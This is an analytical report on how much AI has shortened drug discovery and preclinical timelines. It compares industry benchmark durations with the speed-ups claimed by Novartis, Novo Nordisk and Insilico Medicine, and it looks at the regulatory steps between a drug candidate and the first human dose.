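Estimates differ mostly because they start counting at different points. In the 2010 model, the same hypothetical project takes 12 months to reach the clinic from the choice of a drug candidate, 36 months from the start of lead optimisation, 54 months from the first hits and 66 months from the target. *Timelines of translational science* starts even earlier, at the "initiation" of the technology behind each drug, and reports a median of 29 years before human trials.

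The synthesis norm is hard to reconcile with this timeline. If the last step takes 12 months, a drug that reached people 31.2 months after its synthesis must have existed for about 19 months before the company chose it as a candidate. In the model, that would place its synthesis only five months into a two-year lead optimisation. Chemists would not normally expect to make the molecule that would be chosen so early. Perhaps they often did and then spent more than a year testing it against alternatives, or perhaps companies needed more than 12 months to get from the candidate to the clinic. The averages come from different drugs and companies, so they cannot show which explanation is right.

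The norms also leave out most failures. The two surveys that measured time from synthesis included only compounds that reached human testing. In the 2010 model, the chance of passing all four steps is 0.80 × 0.75 × 0.85 × 0.69, or about 35%, so the 66 months describe roughly one project in three and exclude the time spent on the others.

Leaving out failures can make a company look faster when none of its projects has sped up. Suppose three projects would reach the clinic after 24, 36 and 60 months, an average of 40. If the company drops the slowest one, the average falls to 30 months, a quarter less. Dropping it may well have been sensible, and software that identifies hopeless projects early would be worth paying for because it reduces wasted work, but the other two drugs would reach the clinic no sooner.

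Differences between companies and periods also widen the range of estimates. The surveys that measure time from synthesis excluded drugs that a company had bought in, and the Forum left such drugs out of the phase in which they arrived, so both describe companies working on their own discoveries. The Forum reports medians, while the large Tufts survey reports a mean, which is usually higher because a project can run years late but can't finish years early. In the smaller Tufts survey, the mean and median differed by about four months.

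### What has appeared since 2020

Kimmitt and Vieira reviewed the literature in July 2020 and found plenty of public data on human trials but "a dearth of data" on preclinical development. They listed the shortage of estimates for early discovery as a research gap. These data are scarce because companies have no duty to announce when they start a project or make a molecule, whereas they register their trials and regulators publish approvals.

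Newer figures exist but are not in the open literature. WCG's *R&D Insights & Analytics Report Outline* (2024) lists "Discovery Cycle Time" among the industry benchmarks in the full report but does not give the figure. WCG, a clinical research company, now publishes KMR's benchmarks, so these are probably the successors to the Forum's data. WCG's *2026 R&D Insights & Analytics Report* (2026) also covers cycle times. Drug companies with access to the report can compare themselves with current rivals, but the norms available to everyone else date from before 2013.

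*Pharma R&D Productivity*, an interactive companion to a 2025 paper by Bonabeau, Schacht and Paul, updates the cycle times in Paul's earlier model to 2024 and adds scenarios for AI and for faster work in China. Users can change the durations to see how they affect the cost of a drug, which is a good way to find out what a saved year is worth. However, the durations are still estimated model inputs and do not replace a new survey of when projects started and when they reached the clinic.

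The missing years matter for the claims of 2026. If the time to the clinic kept falling after 2013 for reasons unrelated to AI, the old norms are too long, and a company that compares itself with them will overstate its improvement. If the time rose because companies took on harder targets, the same comparison understates what AI has achieved. A company can avoid this problem by using its own earlier average, provided that it says which years and projects the average covers.

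### How much time is half?

The table converts each norm to months and halves it. "Start unclear" means the published figure has no usable starting point.

| Norm | Period covered | Months | Half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dickson and Gagnon | "Preclinical", start unclear | 18 | 9 |
| Pammolli and colleagues, in Kimmitt and Vieira | "Preclinical", start unclear | 19 | 9.5 |
| DiMasi and colleagues, drugs first tested 1995–2007 | Synthesis to first dose | 31.2 | 15.6 |
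| Davis and colleagues, in Kimmitt and Vieira | "Preclinical", start unclear | about 34 | 17 |
| Tufts survey of 17 programmes, mean | First synthesis to first dose | about 35 | 17 |
| DiMasi and colleagues, drugs first tested 1983–1994 | Synthesis to first dose | 52.0 | 26 |
| Benchmarking Forum, in Bunnage | Project start to formal animal safety studies | about 48 | 24 |
| Paul and colleagues, first three steps | Project start to drug candidate | 54 | 27 |
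| Paul and colleagues, all four steps | Project start to first dose | 66 | 33 |
| Trade press, 2010 | "Discovery and preclinical", start unclear | 78 | 39 |

If a company halves the time it takes "to produce new molecules and move them into the clinic", it saves about 16 months counted from synthesis, or 33 months counted from the start of the project.

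## How large are the cuts that Novartis and Novo Nordisk reported?

The figures Novartis gave Reuters imply that it cut its time to candidate by between a third and a half. Novo Nordisk's figures imply a cut of about 81%, but only in the time its teams spend on design-make-test cycles. The savings are much closer when measured in months, at 12 to 18 for an average Novartis project and about 12 for Novo Nordisk if its cycles ran one after another.

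### Novartis's time to candidate

In the Reuters text that Ya Libnan republished, Fiona Marshall of Novartis said the average time from project start to a drug candidate had fallen from three years to between about 18 months and two years. That is a cut of 33% to 50%. Only the fast end of the range is a halving, and the midpoint, 21 months, is a cut of 42%. An average is normally a single number, so Marshall may have been rounding or giving separate averages for different groups of projects.

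The new figure looks more impressive next to the industry norm. Paul and colleagues allowed 54 months to get from a target to a candidate, or 42 months for a project that already has hits.

| Baseline | Months before | Months now | Months saved | Cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novartis's own earlier average | 36 | 18–24 | 12–18 | 33–50% |
| Paul and colleagues, starting with hits | 42 | 18–24 | 18–24 | 43–57% |
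| Paul and colleagues, starting with a target | 54 | 18–24 | 30–36 | 56–67% |

Only the first row measures a change at Novartis. The last row gives an apparent cut of up to two-thirds, but the company's old average was already 18 months, or a third, below the 54-month norm. Those 18 months make up at least half of the apparent saving and predate the improvement that Marshall described.

The speed-up that Reuters dated to 2026 must have begun earlier. A project that reached its candidate in November 2026 after 18 to 24 months started between November 2024 and May 2025, so whatever made it faster was probably already in use in 2025. Novartis was also changing in other ways in those years. *Daring new directions* (Mijuk, 2024) reported that Marshall had brought research closer to the development and commercial organisations soon after she took over in November 2022.

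Averages for recent projects can also be too short, because the slow projects haven't finished yet. Suppose a company starts ten projects in January 2024, and five of them need 20 months to reach a candidate and the other five need 40. In November 2026, 34 months later, only the faster five have a candidate. Their average is 20 months, although the average for all ten will be 30.

Novartis could have avoided this problem by averaging the timelines of all projects for which it selected a candidate in a given year, including slow ones that began years earlier. Reuters didn't report which method the company used.

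### When does a project start?

Novartis could count from when it picks a target, opens a formal project or has its first hits. Reuters did not report which of these Marshall meant.

The 18 to 24 months probably didn't start with the search for a target. In January 2026, Marshall described such a search for the most common inherited kidney disease, in which cysts grow until the kidneys fail. Her team switched thousands of genes on and off in computer models of the diseased cells, which gave several dozen candidate genes. They then tested these in miniature kidneys grown in a dish and found five promising targets. The search took just under a year, which she presented as fast. If the 18 to 24 months included a search like that, only six to twelve months might be left to find hits and turn them into a candidate.

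The matching norm is then either 54 or 42 months. Marshall also wrote that it can take "several years" to get from a promising hit to a candidate. Three years would fit that, which slightly favours the 42-month norm. Novartis would then have been only 14% faster than the norm before the improvement, rather than the third faster implied by the 54-month norm. But she was writing about drug discovery in general, so this is weak evidence about how her own company measures the time.

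Even Novartis's comparison with itself depends on when a project counts as started, and that point could have changed. Generative models let scientists design and screen molecules on a computer before any laboratory work. If a company does this before it formally opens the project, the project will begin with better molecules and appear to take less time. Paul and colleagues allow 12 months to get from a target to hits, which equals the smaller of the two savings that Marshall's range implies, so a later starting point could, in principle, produce that saving on paper. Nothing in the Reuters story suggests that Novartis did this, but ruling it out would require a definition of "project start" that stayed the same throughout.

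### Novo Nordisk's cycles

Novo Nordisk said AI had cut the number of design-make-test cycles from around eight to three, and the length of each from eight weeks to four. If the cycles run one after another, the total falls from about 64 weeks to 12, a reduction of 81%.

| | Eight-week cycles | Four-week cycles |
|---|---|---|
| Eight cycles | 64 weeks | 32 weeks |
| Three cycles | 24 weeks | 12 weeks |

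Most of the saving seems to come from running fewer cycles, which alone would cut the time by 62.5%, compared with 50% for halving the length of each cycle. But the split depends on the order of the calculation, because a dropped cycle can't also be shortened. Dropping five eight-week cycles first saves 40 weeks, and halving the remaining three saves another 12. Halving all eight cycles first saves 32 weeks, and dropping five of the shorter cycles then saves 20.

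The 81% cut applies only to the cycles. Most of them take place during lead optimisation, which lasts 24 months in the model by Paul and colleagues. The original 64 weeks of cycles take up about 15 of those months, leaving around nine for other work, such as longer animal experiments and making larger amounts of the best compounds. If that work takes as long as before, saving 52 weeks would halve the stage to 12 months and reduce the time to candidate from 54 months to 42, or by 22%.

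This also makes Novo Nordisk's figures easier to reconcile with Novartis's. If Novartis had saved the same 12 months on its cycles and nothing elsewhere, its average would have fallen from 36 months to 24, the slow end of its new range. To reach 18 months, it would have needed to save another six, perhaps in finding hits. The companies work on different drugs, so the comparison doesn't confirm either figure, but the gap between 81% and 33–50% is no reason to doubt them.

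The calculation assumes that cycles run end to end, but they often overlap. Chemists can start on the next batch of molecules while biologists are still testing the last one. If each cycle began halfway through the one before, eight cycles of eight weeks would take 36 weeks, and three cycles of four weeks would take eight weeks. The reduction would still be 78%, but the project would save only 28 weeks instead of 52. Calculating how much sooner a candidate arrives therefore requires the calendar dates as well as the number and length of the cycles.

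Eight cycles is also a low starting number. The 2025 review *Digital Alchemy* put the usual count with older methods at dozens of rounds. Novo Nordisk may group several small rounds into one cycle, or count only the cycles after it has a good lead. Reuters did not report whether three cycles is Novo Nordisk's average or what its best teams achieve.

A general 24-month stage may also be a poor match for Novo Nordisk's peptide projects, because chemists make peptides differently from ordinary tablet drugs. Peptides are short chains of amino acids, like the one in the company's obesity drug Wegovy, and Novo Nordisk does much of its work on them. In a job advertisement, the company describes a Peptide Research department that discovers and develops peptides and proteins for both oral and injectable medicines.

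The company has also given its own older baseline, which covers a longer period. In McKinsey's *Advancing R&D for chronic diseases with AI*, an undated interview, Marcus Schindler, then Novo Nordisk's chief scientific officer, said a drug took 1,500 days on average from entering the pipeline to human testing, and that the company hoped to reach 500. Saving 52 weeks would be a little over a third of that reduction. Schindler didn't define "entering the pipeline", so how much of the 1,500 days came before the company chose a candidate is unclear.

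### How predictions reduce the number of cycles

Better predictions save cycles because a team can reject more of the compounds that would fail before making them, as with compound B in the invented asthma project. That project had only a few properties to balance, whereas Marshall wrote that chemists at Novartis balance 20 or 30 at once.

With that many properties, a small gain in accuracy can save several cycles. Suppose a molecule must pass on 20 properties, and the team's best design has an independent 90% chance of passing on each. The design then has about a 12% chance of passing on all 20 (0.9²⁰), and the team would need around eight tries on average. If better models raise the chance for each property to 95%, the chance of passing on all 20 rises to about 36% (0.95²⁰), and the average falls to just under three tries.

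These percentages are invented, and real properties are not independent. Chemists also learn from each failure, so later tries should have better odds. But the example shows that a model need not be nearly always right to cut the number of cycles from eight to three, since modest improvements across many properties might be enough.

Marshall's most detailed example is a project on Huntington's disease, an inherited disorder that destroys brain cells. Novartis wanted a molecular glue degrader, a molecule that sticks a harmful protein to the cell's waste-disposal system. Such molecules are hard to get into the brain when patients swallow them. The team used generative AI to design 15 million possible compounds and built models to predict properties such as how well each would enter the brain. They worked with only about 60 compounds in the laboratory, although Marshall would have expected to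 synthesise thousands.

The result was a potent scaffold that can enter the brain. A scaffold is the core structure on which chemists build variants, and this one still needed optimisation, so reaching a candidate would take more than 60 molecules. "Thousands" is Marshall's estimate of what the project would have needed without AI, since Novartis didn't also run it without AI. Teams usually test hundreds of compounds between hits and finalists, and compared with that number the saving is smaller but still large.

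Making fewer molecules doesn't necessarily mean running fewer cycles. Sixty molecules take one cycle if chemists make them all together, and six if they make ten at a time. Of these two numbers, Marshall gave only the molecules and Novo Nordisk gave only the cycles. A company can also reduce its cycles by making more molecules in each. Three cycles of 100 are quicker than eight cycles of 30, but the chemists have to make 300 molecules instead of 240, so extra laboratory capacity could explain much of the saving. Novo Nordisk would need to publish both numbers for the same projects to show whether it does.

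Safety predictions can save cycles by helping chemists avoid a whole family of molecules. Novartis keeps more than 30 years of its animal and human studies in a database called Data42. Marshall's team used it to build AI models that predict whether a compound will harm the heart, and applied them to molecules from one of the company's programmes. The models predicted a strong risk for some that had looked promising, and laboratory tests confirmed it. The company can now avoid similar compounds in later projects.

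An early warning can also lengthen the time to candidate, because chemists may need another cycle or two to remove a heart risk that they would otherwise have found only in the formal safety studies. The extra cycles would be well worth it, but they would increase the company's average time to candidate.

Novartis' *Smarter decisions at scale* (2026), published in July, says generative chemistry gets teams from a hypothesis to a drug candidate in fewer iterations, and lists shorter cycles as one aim of the company's AI tools. It gives no cycle counts or durations, so it supports Marshall's explanation but not her figures.

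### What makes each cycle shorter

Software alone is unlikely to halve the length of a cycle, because laboratory work takes most of the time. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an eight-week cycle consists of one week of design, four of making the molecules, two of testing and one of analysis. If AI reduced design and analysis to almost nothing, the cycle would still take six weeks. To get down to four, the company would also have to make and test its molecules in four weeks instead of six.

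AI can help with this indirectly, by proposing molecules that take fewer chemical steps to make or by replacing a slow test with a prediction. Much of the remaining time saving has to come from robots and better organisation. Molecules often wait for a free machine, for the next weekly run of a test or for someone to enter the results, and a company can cut those waits without AI.

Novo Nordisk has invested heavily in automation, but its most prominent project came too late to explain the figures. Novo Nordisk's *Novo opens state-of-the-art AI lab and launches global incubator program* (2026) announced the opening of a research site in Waltham, Massachusetts, on 2 December, about two weeks after the Reuters story. Robinson's *Novo Invests US$250m in AI-Powered Research Lab Facility* (2026) reports that the site cost $250 million and includes an autonomous laboratory that can run experiments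 around the clock.

Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company that had already done research for Novo Nordisk, is supplying that laboratory. Chowdhry explained in *Ginkgo Bioworks To Build Autonomous Lab At Novo's New U.S. R&D Site* that the laboratory combines robotic carts, which scientists can rearrange for different experiments, with software that runs them. In such a laboratory, an AI system could write the protocol for an experiment, send it to the robots, analyse the results and use them to plan the next one. Scientists would still set the goals and interpret the findings.

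Working through the night removes the hours when samples sit idle until staff return. It doesn't speed up the chemistry or biology, so a 12-hour reaction still takes 12 hours, and cells that need three days to respond to a drug still need three days. The gain should therefore be largest for tests with many short steps and smallest for tests that are mostly waiting.

Several of Novo Nordisk's AI partnerships are also recent. It signed one with OpenAI in April 2026, according to Fierce Biotech. In August it opened a joint centre in London with Amazon Web Services, which aims to shorten the whole path from a target to the first human dose (Pinching, 2026, *Novo Nordisk and AWS form AI partnership to speed drug discovery*). In September it announced a collaboration with Anthropic, which initially aims to test Anthropic's research software on specific tasks (Novo Nordisk, 2026, *Novo and Anthropic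 will collaborate to advance drug discovery with Claude*). Three four-week cycles take 12 weeks, so a few projects could have run all three since April. But if the company's figures describe its typical project, most of the improvement probably came from older tools.

Those older tools probably include models made for the peptides and small proteins that Novo Nordisk develops. In another job advertisement, the company asks for a scientist to predict how such molecules will behave, partly from their structure, and to work with laboratory scientists on improving drug candidates. Schindler told McKinsey that when he joined in 2018, the company was only just digitalising its lab books. If the eight-week cycles date from around then, some of the saved weeks may have come from no longer keeping records on paper.

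The models also need data from the experiments they are supposed to replace. A project that runs three cycles instead of eight may produce fewer measurements, leaving less data to train the next project's models unless the company collects it in some other way. Patrick Schorderet, Novo Nordisk's head of AI execution in research and development, said in ICT&Health's *Pharma needs to cut development times in half by 2040* (2025) that drug companies' historical data is often too scarce for training AI and hard to clean, with much of it in spreadsheets on personal computers. Novo Nordisk therefore planned to use automation and robotics to generate more data in 2026 than it had in the previous 50 years.

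## Did the stretch from drug candidate to first dose get shorter too?

Large drug companies have so far credited AI with saving only weeks between the choice of a drug candidate and the first dose in people, a period that usually lasts one to two years. None of the company figures in the Reuters story that Ya Libnan republished covers this period. If its length didn't change while Novartis cut its time to candidate from 36 months to between 18 and 24, the company's total time to clinic fell by 19% to 38%.

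### What fills the months between candidate and clinic

Estimates of the time from candidate to clinic vary widely. Paul and colleagues allowed 12 months in their 2010 model, while *Why Biotech Companies Go to Australia to Test New Drugs* (2026) puts it at about 26.5 months in the US. That report comes from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank that wants lighter US rules for first human trials. IFP relied on interviews with biotechnology executives and investors, and on the little information that companies and the FDA publish. The report also gives 18 to 24 months without explaining the difference, so its estimate is rough.

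The company first has to make enough of the drug. A few milligrams of a compound are enough for most laboratory tests, but dosing animals for weeks can take hundreds of grams, and a recipe that worked in a flask may fail in a larger vessel. Chemists run many batches under different conditions and write a protocol for every step, which alone can take several months, according to IFP. They also have to make a batch for people under good manufacturing practice, a set of rules for facilities, staff and records.

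AI could reduce the trial and error by predicting which conditions are worth trying. But companies spend much of the time proving that the product is what it should be. For a new biologic or cell therapy, developing and validating a single potency test can take six months to a year. Companies also store samples of the drug and check at intervals whether it has degraded, and software can't shorten a six-month storage period.

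Many companies could store the samples for less time. *Operation TrialBlazer* (2026), the US health department's plan for speeding up early trials, notes that some companies file more than six months of stability data, although FDA guidance calls only for enough to cover the planned trial. Companies told IFP that FDA reviewers typically want several months of data anyway. If the companies are right, clearer guidance will help only if reviewers follow it.

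Formulation, the work of turning the drug into something people can take, seems less likely to delay a project. Campbell, Barrett and colleagues, in *A pharmaceutical industry survey results on the cycle time, drivers and enablers*, measured the time from "dose limiting toxicity" (presumably the animal studies that find the highest tolerable dose) to the first dose in people. The median was 15 months for ordinary tablets and capsules, 16.5 months for capsules that contain only the drug substance, and 17.4 months for intravenous solutions. Capsules of pure drug need the least formulation, so they should have been the quickest if formulation determined how long this stage took. The medians come from different projects, though, and companies may choose the simple capsule for their more difficult drugs.

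Software can't shorten the animal safety studies below a minimum length, because dosing generally has to last at least as long as the planned trial. Pathologists then examine the animals' tissues, and the laboratory writes its report. For antibodies, the animal studies typically last one to six months and use about 144 primates at $50,000 each, according to FDA figures that Reuters reported in September 2025. The animals alone therefore cost about $7 million.

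AI may still save time by helping companies predict which candidates would fail these studies and avoid them. In the model by Paul and colleagues, 31% of candidates fail between selection and the first human trial, and a company whose candidate fails has to turn to another molecule.

Writing the IND, the application to begin human trials, takes only a few weeks once the data are ready, according to IFP. The FDA then has 30 days to review it, about 4% of IFP's 26.5-month total, so eliminating the review would barely shorten the process. The period before filing is much longer. HHS reports an average of 380 days between a company's request for a preliminary meeting with the FDA and its filing, with a range of almost 700 days. Much of the manufacturing and animal work probably happens in that time, but companies often wait up to 60 days just for the meeting.

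Ethics approval and hospital contracts add about six months after the filing by IFP's estimate, and up to 13 months according to HHS. US ethics boards usually wait until the FDA has finished its review, and each hospital negotiates its own terms on payment and liability. AI can draft a contract quickly, but lawyers on both sides still have to agree to it. In Australia, where IFP estimates 19 months for the whole period from drug candidate to first dose, hospitals use a common contract, and one committee reviews both the science and the ethics. Manufacturing is the largest part of the gap between the two countries.

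### Saving most of a year by reorganising the work

Companies can shorten this period a great deal without AI. The consultancy McKinsey estimates in *Fast to first-in-human* that companies normally take 21 to 26 months to get from nominating a candidate to the first trial, and that a well-organised company can do it in 12 to 15.

| Step | Usual months | Months when streamlined |
|---|---|---|
| Nomination to approval of the candidate | 8–11 | 4–6 |
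| Approval to start of the first trial | 13–15 | 8–9 |
| Whole period | 21–26 | 12–15 |

That is a cut of a little over 40%, and McKinsey found nearly the same cut for small molecules (42%) and biologics (43%). The figures come from McKinsey's own analysis, and the firm sells advice on this kind of improvement. It does not report how many projects it studied or how many reached the faster times.

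Much of the time saved comes from starting tasks before earlier ones have finished. For example, a company might pay for the batch for human trials while the animal studies are still running. If the drug then harms the animals, the company has wasted the money, so this approach suits drugs that it is fairly confident about or badly wants to get to market first.

Simpler internal reviews save time too. McKinsey recommends fewer approval meetings with fewer people, and time reserved in reviewers' calendars so that projects don't wait for approval. It also suggests agreeing terms with contractors in advance and using lighter procedures for moving early material into the production suite. That move can take months under the rules a company uses for commercial drugs.

 

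McKinsey's later article, *Operational excellence in biopharma research and early development*, says companies can also write parts of the IND from audited draft reports of the animal studies instead of waiting five to ten weeks for the final data files. The article repeats the figure of 12 to 15 months and attributes it to process improvements. McKinsey expects automation and AI to bring "even greater gains" but gives no figure for this period.

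HHS says that Chinese companies now get from early discovery to an IND 50% to 70% faster than the rest of the world, after public investment rose and reforms cut approval backlogs. Those figures include discovery, so they don't show how much of the time saved comes after a company chooses a candidate.

### What companies claim for AI after the candidate

AI most clearly saves time on paperwork. At a healthcare conference in January 2026, seven large drug companies and six smaller ones said AI was saving weeks on tasks such as drafting regulatory documents and finding trial sites and participants (Farhat, 2026, *AI Reshapes Drug Development Workflows, But Breakthrough Molecules Still Elusive*). Writing the IND takes only a few weeks, so faster drafting can't save much more than that before the first dose.

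AstraZeneca has a much more ambitious goal of halving its manufacturing development time with its AI Development Agent. According to Fierce Biotech, the system is meant for synthetic drugs and draws on simulations, data and the company's own expertise. Fierce Biotech reported no deadline or results.

Even if AstraZeneca succeeds, the first dose may not come sooner by the same amount. Suppose a company needs four months to make enough drug for its animal studies and another eight to make the batch for people. The animal studies take six months and start once their material is ready, so they finish in month 10, and the human batch is ready in month 12. If AI halves all the manufacturing time, the human batch is ready in month 6, but the animal studies run from month 2 to month 8. The company saves four months instead of six because it has to wait for the animal studies to finish.

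The filing, the FDA's review and the hospital contracts come next. If they take another eight months, the whole period falls by a fifth, from 20 months to 16. Some of AstraZeneca's saving might also come after the first dose, since a company doesn't need a finished commercial process for its first trial and usually keeps developing one while the trials run.

### The FDA's move away from animal testing

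The FDA could shorten this period more directly by asking for fewer animal studies. In April 2025 it set out a plan to make them the exception in safety testing within three to five years, starting with antibody drugs. Companies would rely more on computer models, tests on human cells, and organs-on-chips (small devices lined with such cells). AI is one of several methods that could benefit.

So far the FDA has mostly changed its advice and wording. It published draft guidance on antibodies in December 2025, on the new methods generally in March 2026, and on certain cancer drugs in May. HHS still listed all three as drafts in June. Industry and laboratory-animal groups have since asked the FDA to stay flexible about when cancer drugs need animal data, according to RAPS's *Stakeholders call for flexibility in guidance aimed at reducing animal testing*.

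On 21 September, the FDA announced a rule that replaces terms such as "animal tests" with "nonclinical tests" throughout its regulations (FDA, 2026). This removes any suggestion that only animals can provide safety evidence. But the rule doesn't prohibit animal studies or change the standard of evidence, so a company still has to convince reviewers that its alternative is good enough. The agency also opened a database with 25 examples of non-animal methods in use, which should help companies judge what it will accept.

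Congress has also been moving to reduce animal testing. A 2022 law ended the federal requirement for animal tests, and a new bill, the FDA Modernization Act 3.0, would make the FDA fully implement that change. The House passed the bill in July 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *House advances Carter’s bipartisan bill to reduce animal testing in drug development* (2026). The Senate had passed its own version in December 2025, and both chambers must pass the same text before it becomes law, according to *Despite Modernization Act FDA Still Requiring Animal Testing*, by the campaign group Species Unite.

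These changes will probably help antibodies before they help small molecules. Companies have traditionally tested small molecules in two species, and HHS says one could be enough in certain cases. Dropping a species saves animals and money, but it saves little time if the laboratory would have dosed both at once. Companies that also want to sell a drug abroad may have to run the studies anyway. Experts cited in RAPS's *Experts say FDA’s plan to reduce animal testing is already seeing success* named international harmonisation as one of the remaining challenges.

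HHS expects a larger reduction, of up to 6 to 12 months, if companies stop generating manufacturing and safety data that a first trial doesn't need. HHS (2026) launched its effort to cut this unneeded work on 22 June, too late to explain much of what drug companies told Reuters in November.

### How much sooner does a drug reach the clinic?

The effect of a faster discovery stage on the whole time to clinic depends on how much of that time discovery used to take:

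**overall cut = share of the time affected × cut within that share**

Novartis used to take an average of 36 months to reach a candidate. If reaching the clinic took another 12 months, as in the model by Paul and colleagues, discovery made up 36 of the 48 months, or 75%. If those 12 months stay the same, halving discovery cuts the total by 37.5%, and cutting it by a third, the slow end of Novartis's range, cuts the total by 25%.

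| Time from candidate to clinic, unchanged | Time to clinic before | Time to clinic now | Overall cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months (Paul and colleagues) | 48 months | 30–36 months | 25–38% |
| 13–15 months (McKinsey, from approval) | 49–51 months | 31–39 months | 24–37% |
| 21–26 months (McKinsey, from nomination) | 57–62 months | 39–50 months | 19–32% |

The middle row accounts for a possible overlap between the Novartis and McKinsey timelines. McKinsey starts when a team nominates a candidate and allows 8 to 11 months for the company to approve it. If Novartis counts a molecule as a drug candidate only after approval, the last row includes those months twice. Starting from approval also brings McKinsey's estimate close to the older model's 12 months, which suggests that much of the difference between them comes from the starting point.

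All three rows are illustrations because they combine Novartis's discovery times with other people's estimates of the stage from drug candidate to first dose. Novartis may complete that stage faster or slower than either estimate, and it may have sped that stage up too.

If Novartis cut the early stage by no more than half, it would have had to cut the later stage by at least half to halve the whole time to clinic, because the overall cut is a weighted average of the cuts in the two stages. If the later stage normally takes 12 months, the target would be 24 months in total. A project that took 18 months to reach a candidate would have six months left for manufacturing, animal studies, the filing and the hospital contracts, and one that took 24 months would have no time left for them.

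A company could come close to halving its time to clinic by combining the best figures for both stages. If it cut discovery from 36 months to 18 and the later stage from McKinsey's usual 21–26 months to the streamlined 12–15, the total would fall by about 47%. It could fairly call that nearly half, but 9 to 11 of the 27 to 29 months saved would come from the later stage, where McKinsey attributes the faster pace to better organisation.

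Halving the time is even harder if the period starts when chemists make the molecule that eventually goes into people. The design-make-test cycles that Novo Nordisk shortened come mostly before that point, so running fewer of them would hardly change the time from synthesis to clinic. The remaining time goes mostly to testing, manufacturing and paperwork for that molecule.

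## What do the records of AI-first drug companies show?

AI-first drug companies, which built their research around AI from the start, report reaching a drug candidate in about 9 to 18 months. Novartis now reports 18 to 24 months. Timelines after that stage look much more ordinary. Rentosertib, a lung drug from the AI-first company Insilico Medicine, took about 18 months to become a candidate, and the first volunteers received it nine months later.

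### Insilico's 22 candidates

Insilico Medicine (2025), which uses AI both to pick targets and to design molecules, published figures for the 22 candidates it had named between 2021 and 2024. The projects took about 13 months on average, and each needed about 70 newly made molecules. The fastest took nine months, and the slowest took 18 months and 79 molecules.

Insilico calls a molecule a candidate when only the IND-enabling studies remain before human trials. By then the company has typically measured how tightly the molecule binds, how quickly liver enzymes break it down, and how mice, rats and dogs absorb and clear it. It has also tested whether the molecule works in an animal model and run early safety studies in several species. These checks are fairly comprehensive, so Insilico's short timelines probably don't result from naming candidates unusually early.

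The company also reported a 100% success rate for moving candidates into IND-enabling studies, excluding those it dropped for strategic reasons. That rate means little, because a company can start those studies whenever it chooses. Passing them is harder, and 69% of candidates do so in the 2010 model by Paul and colleagues.

The slowest project was presumably rentosertib, since Insilico gives the same 18 months for it. That time included the search for a target, whereas other projects began with targets that drug companies already knew well. ISM5411, a drug for inflammatory bowel disease, blocks enzymes that existing anaemia drugs also block. It became a candidate in 12 months, although chemists made about 115 molecules for it, more than for the slowest project.

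Insilico has also picked its diseases partly for speed. According to its *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026), it chose areas with plenty of patient data, which let its software find targets and move drugs forward quickly. A large company that has to cover diseases with little data could use the same software and still be slower on average.

### Three baselines in five years

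Insilico has compared its timelines with three different estimates of how long conventional research takes. Insilico Medicine's *AI-discovered Novel Antifibrotic Drug Goes First-in-Human* (2021) gave three to six years for a typical programme. The company's estimate was 2.5 to 4 years in February 2025 and 4.5 years in August 2026.

| Year | Insilico's time to candidate | Conventional time it gave | Implied cut |
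|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Just under 18 months (rentosertib) | 3–6 years | 50–75% |
| 2025 | About 13 months (average of 22) | 2.5–4 years | 57–73% |
| 2026 | 12–18 months (average, given as a range) | 4.5 years | 67–78% |

The implied cut in timelines grew between 2025 and 2026 because the baseline got longer. There is little sign that Insilico got faster. Its obesity drug ISM0676, one of the newer candidates, took 14 months and just under 200 molecules, both above the earlier averages.

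The 4.5-year figure matches the 54 months that Paul and colleagues allowed from a target to a candidate, so it is not invented. *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop with multimodal AI*, a 2026 review, uses three to five years. Novartis's old average of three years is a useful check because it comes from a real company, and Insilico's 13 months are 64% shorter than that.

Insilico wrote in 2025 that standards for these milestones vary from company to company, but its 2026 report calls the candidate an "industry-standard milestone" and a widely accepted benchmark. The 2025 description is more accurate. The 2026 report also defends measuring only as far as the candidate, on the grounds that this captures the phase the company's AI directly influences. That is a reasonable way to measure the software, but it leaves out the later stages of drug development, where the software helps least.

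The starting date used for these timelines also varies. Insilico and the Chinese company Fosun Pharma set the nine-month record with a cancer drug that blocks an enzyme called QPCTL. According to Insilico Medicine's *From Start to Phase 1 in 30 Months* (2022), the partners chose that candidate less than 40 days after announcing their collaboration. Both figures can be right if most of the work came before the announcement.

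Insilico's 2026 report also gives a similar figure for a candidate named eight months after the company signed an agreement with Hisun Pharmaceutical. Eight months would be a new record if the project began with the agreement. But if Insilico was already working on the target, as it must have been with QPCTL, the project took longer.

### 31 candidates, 13 clearances

By early 2025, Insilico had named 22 drug candidates, and regulators had cleared 10 of them for human trials, according to Fierce Biotech's *Insilico Medicine provides benchmark timelines from its 22 AI-designed drug candidates*. By 30 June 2026, it had named nine more candidates but gained only three more clearances, for totals of 31 and 13, according to Insilico Medicine (2026). By mid-August 2026, it had 33 candidates.

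These totals are good evidence that Insilico can find candidates repeatedly. They don't give an average time to clinic, which would require each drug's start date and first-dose date.

Insilico's records show that many of its drug candidates go a long time without clearance for human trials. Only 13 had clearance in June 2026, so at least nine of the 22 named by the end of 2024 still lacked it 18 months later. In the model by Paul and colleagues, a successful candidate takes 12 months to reach its first human dose. Some of the nine may have failed their safety studies, and Insilico may have shelved others or be looking for a partner to pay for the next step.

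Insilico often licenses its drug candidates to other companies. Six of its ten programmes in clinical development are collaborations, and drug discovery and pipeline deals brought in 97% of its revenue in the first half of 2026. Insilico can therefore earn money from a new candidate well before any patient receives it, which gives the company good reason to count candidates and advertise how quickly it finds them.

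Clearance can also come long before the first dose. The FDA cleared ISM3412, a cancer drug, in April 2024, and Insilico Medicine announced the first patient in June 2025. The 14-month gap is longer than the company's average time to find a candidate. First trials of cancer drugs usually enrol patients rather than healthy volunteers, which may explain some of the delay.

People in one country can also receive a drug before regulators in another clear it for trials. Volunteers in Australia received ISM8969, an anti-inflammatory drug, in June 2026, a month before China cleared it for trials there. The number of clearances is therefore a rough measure of how many drugs have reached people and a worse measure of how quickly they did.

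### Rentosertib, from target to first dose

Rentosertib, also known as ISM001-055 or INS018_055, is a small-molecule drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* (Ren, Aliper and colleagues, 2024) describes how Insilico found it. The company's software ranked possible targets using data from patients' tissue, maps of protein interactions, and the scientific literature, and placed an enzyme called TNIK first. A second program then ran 30 generative models in parallel to propose molecules that would fit a pocket in the enzyme.

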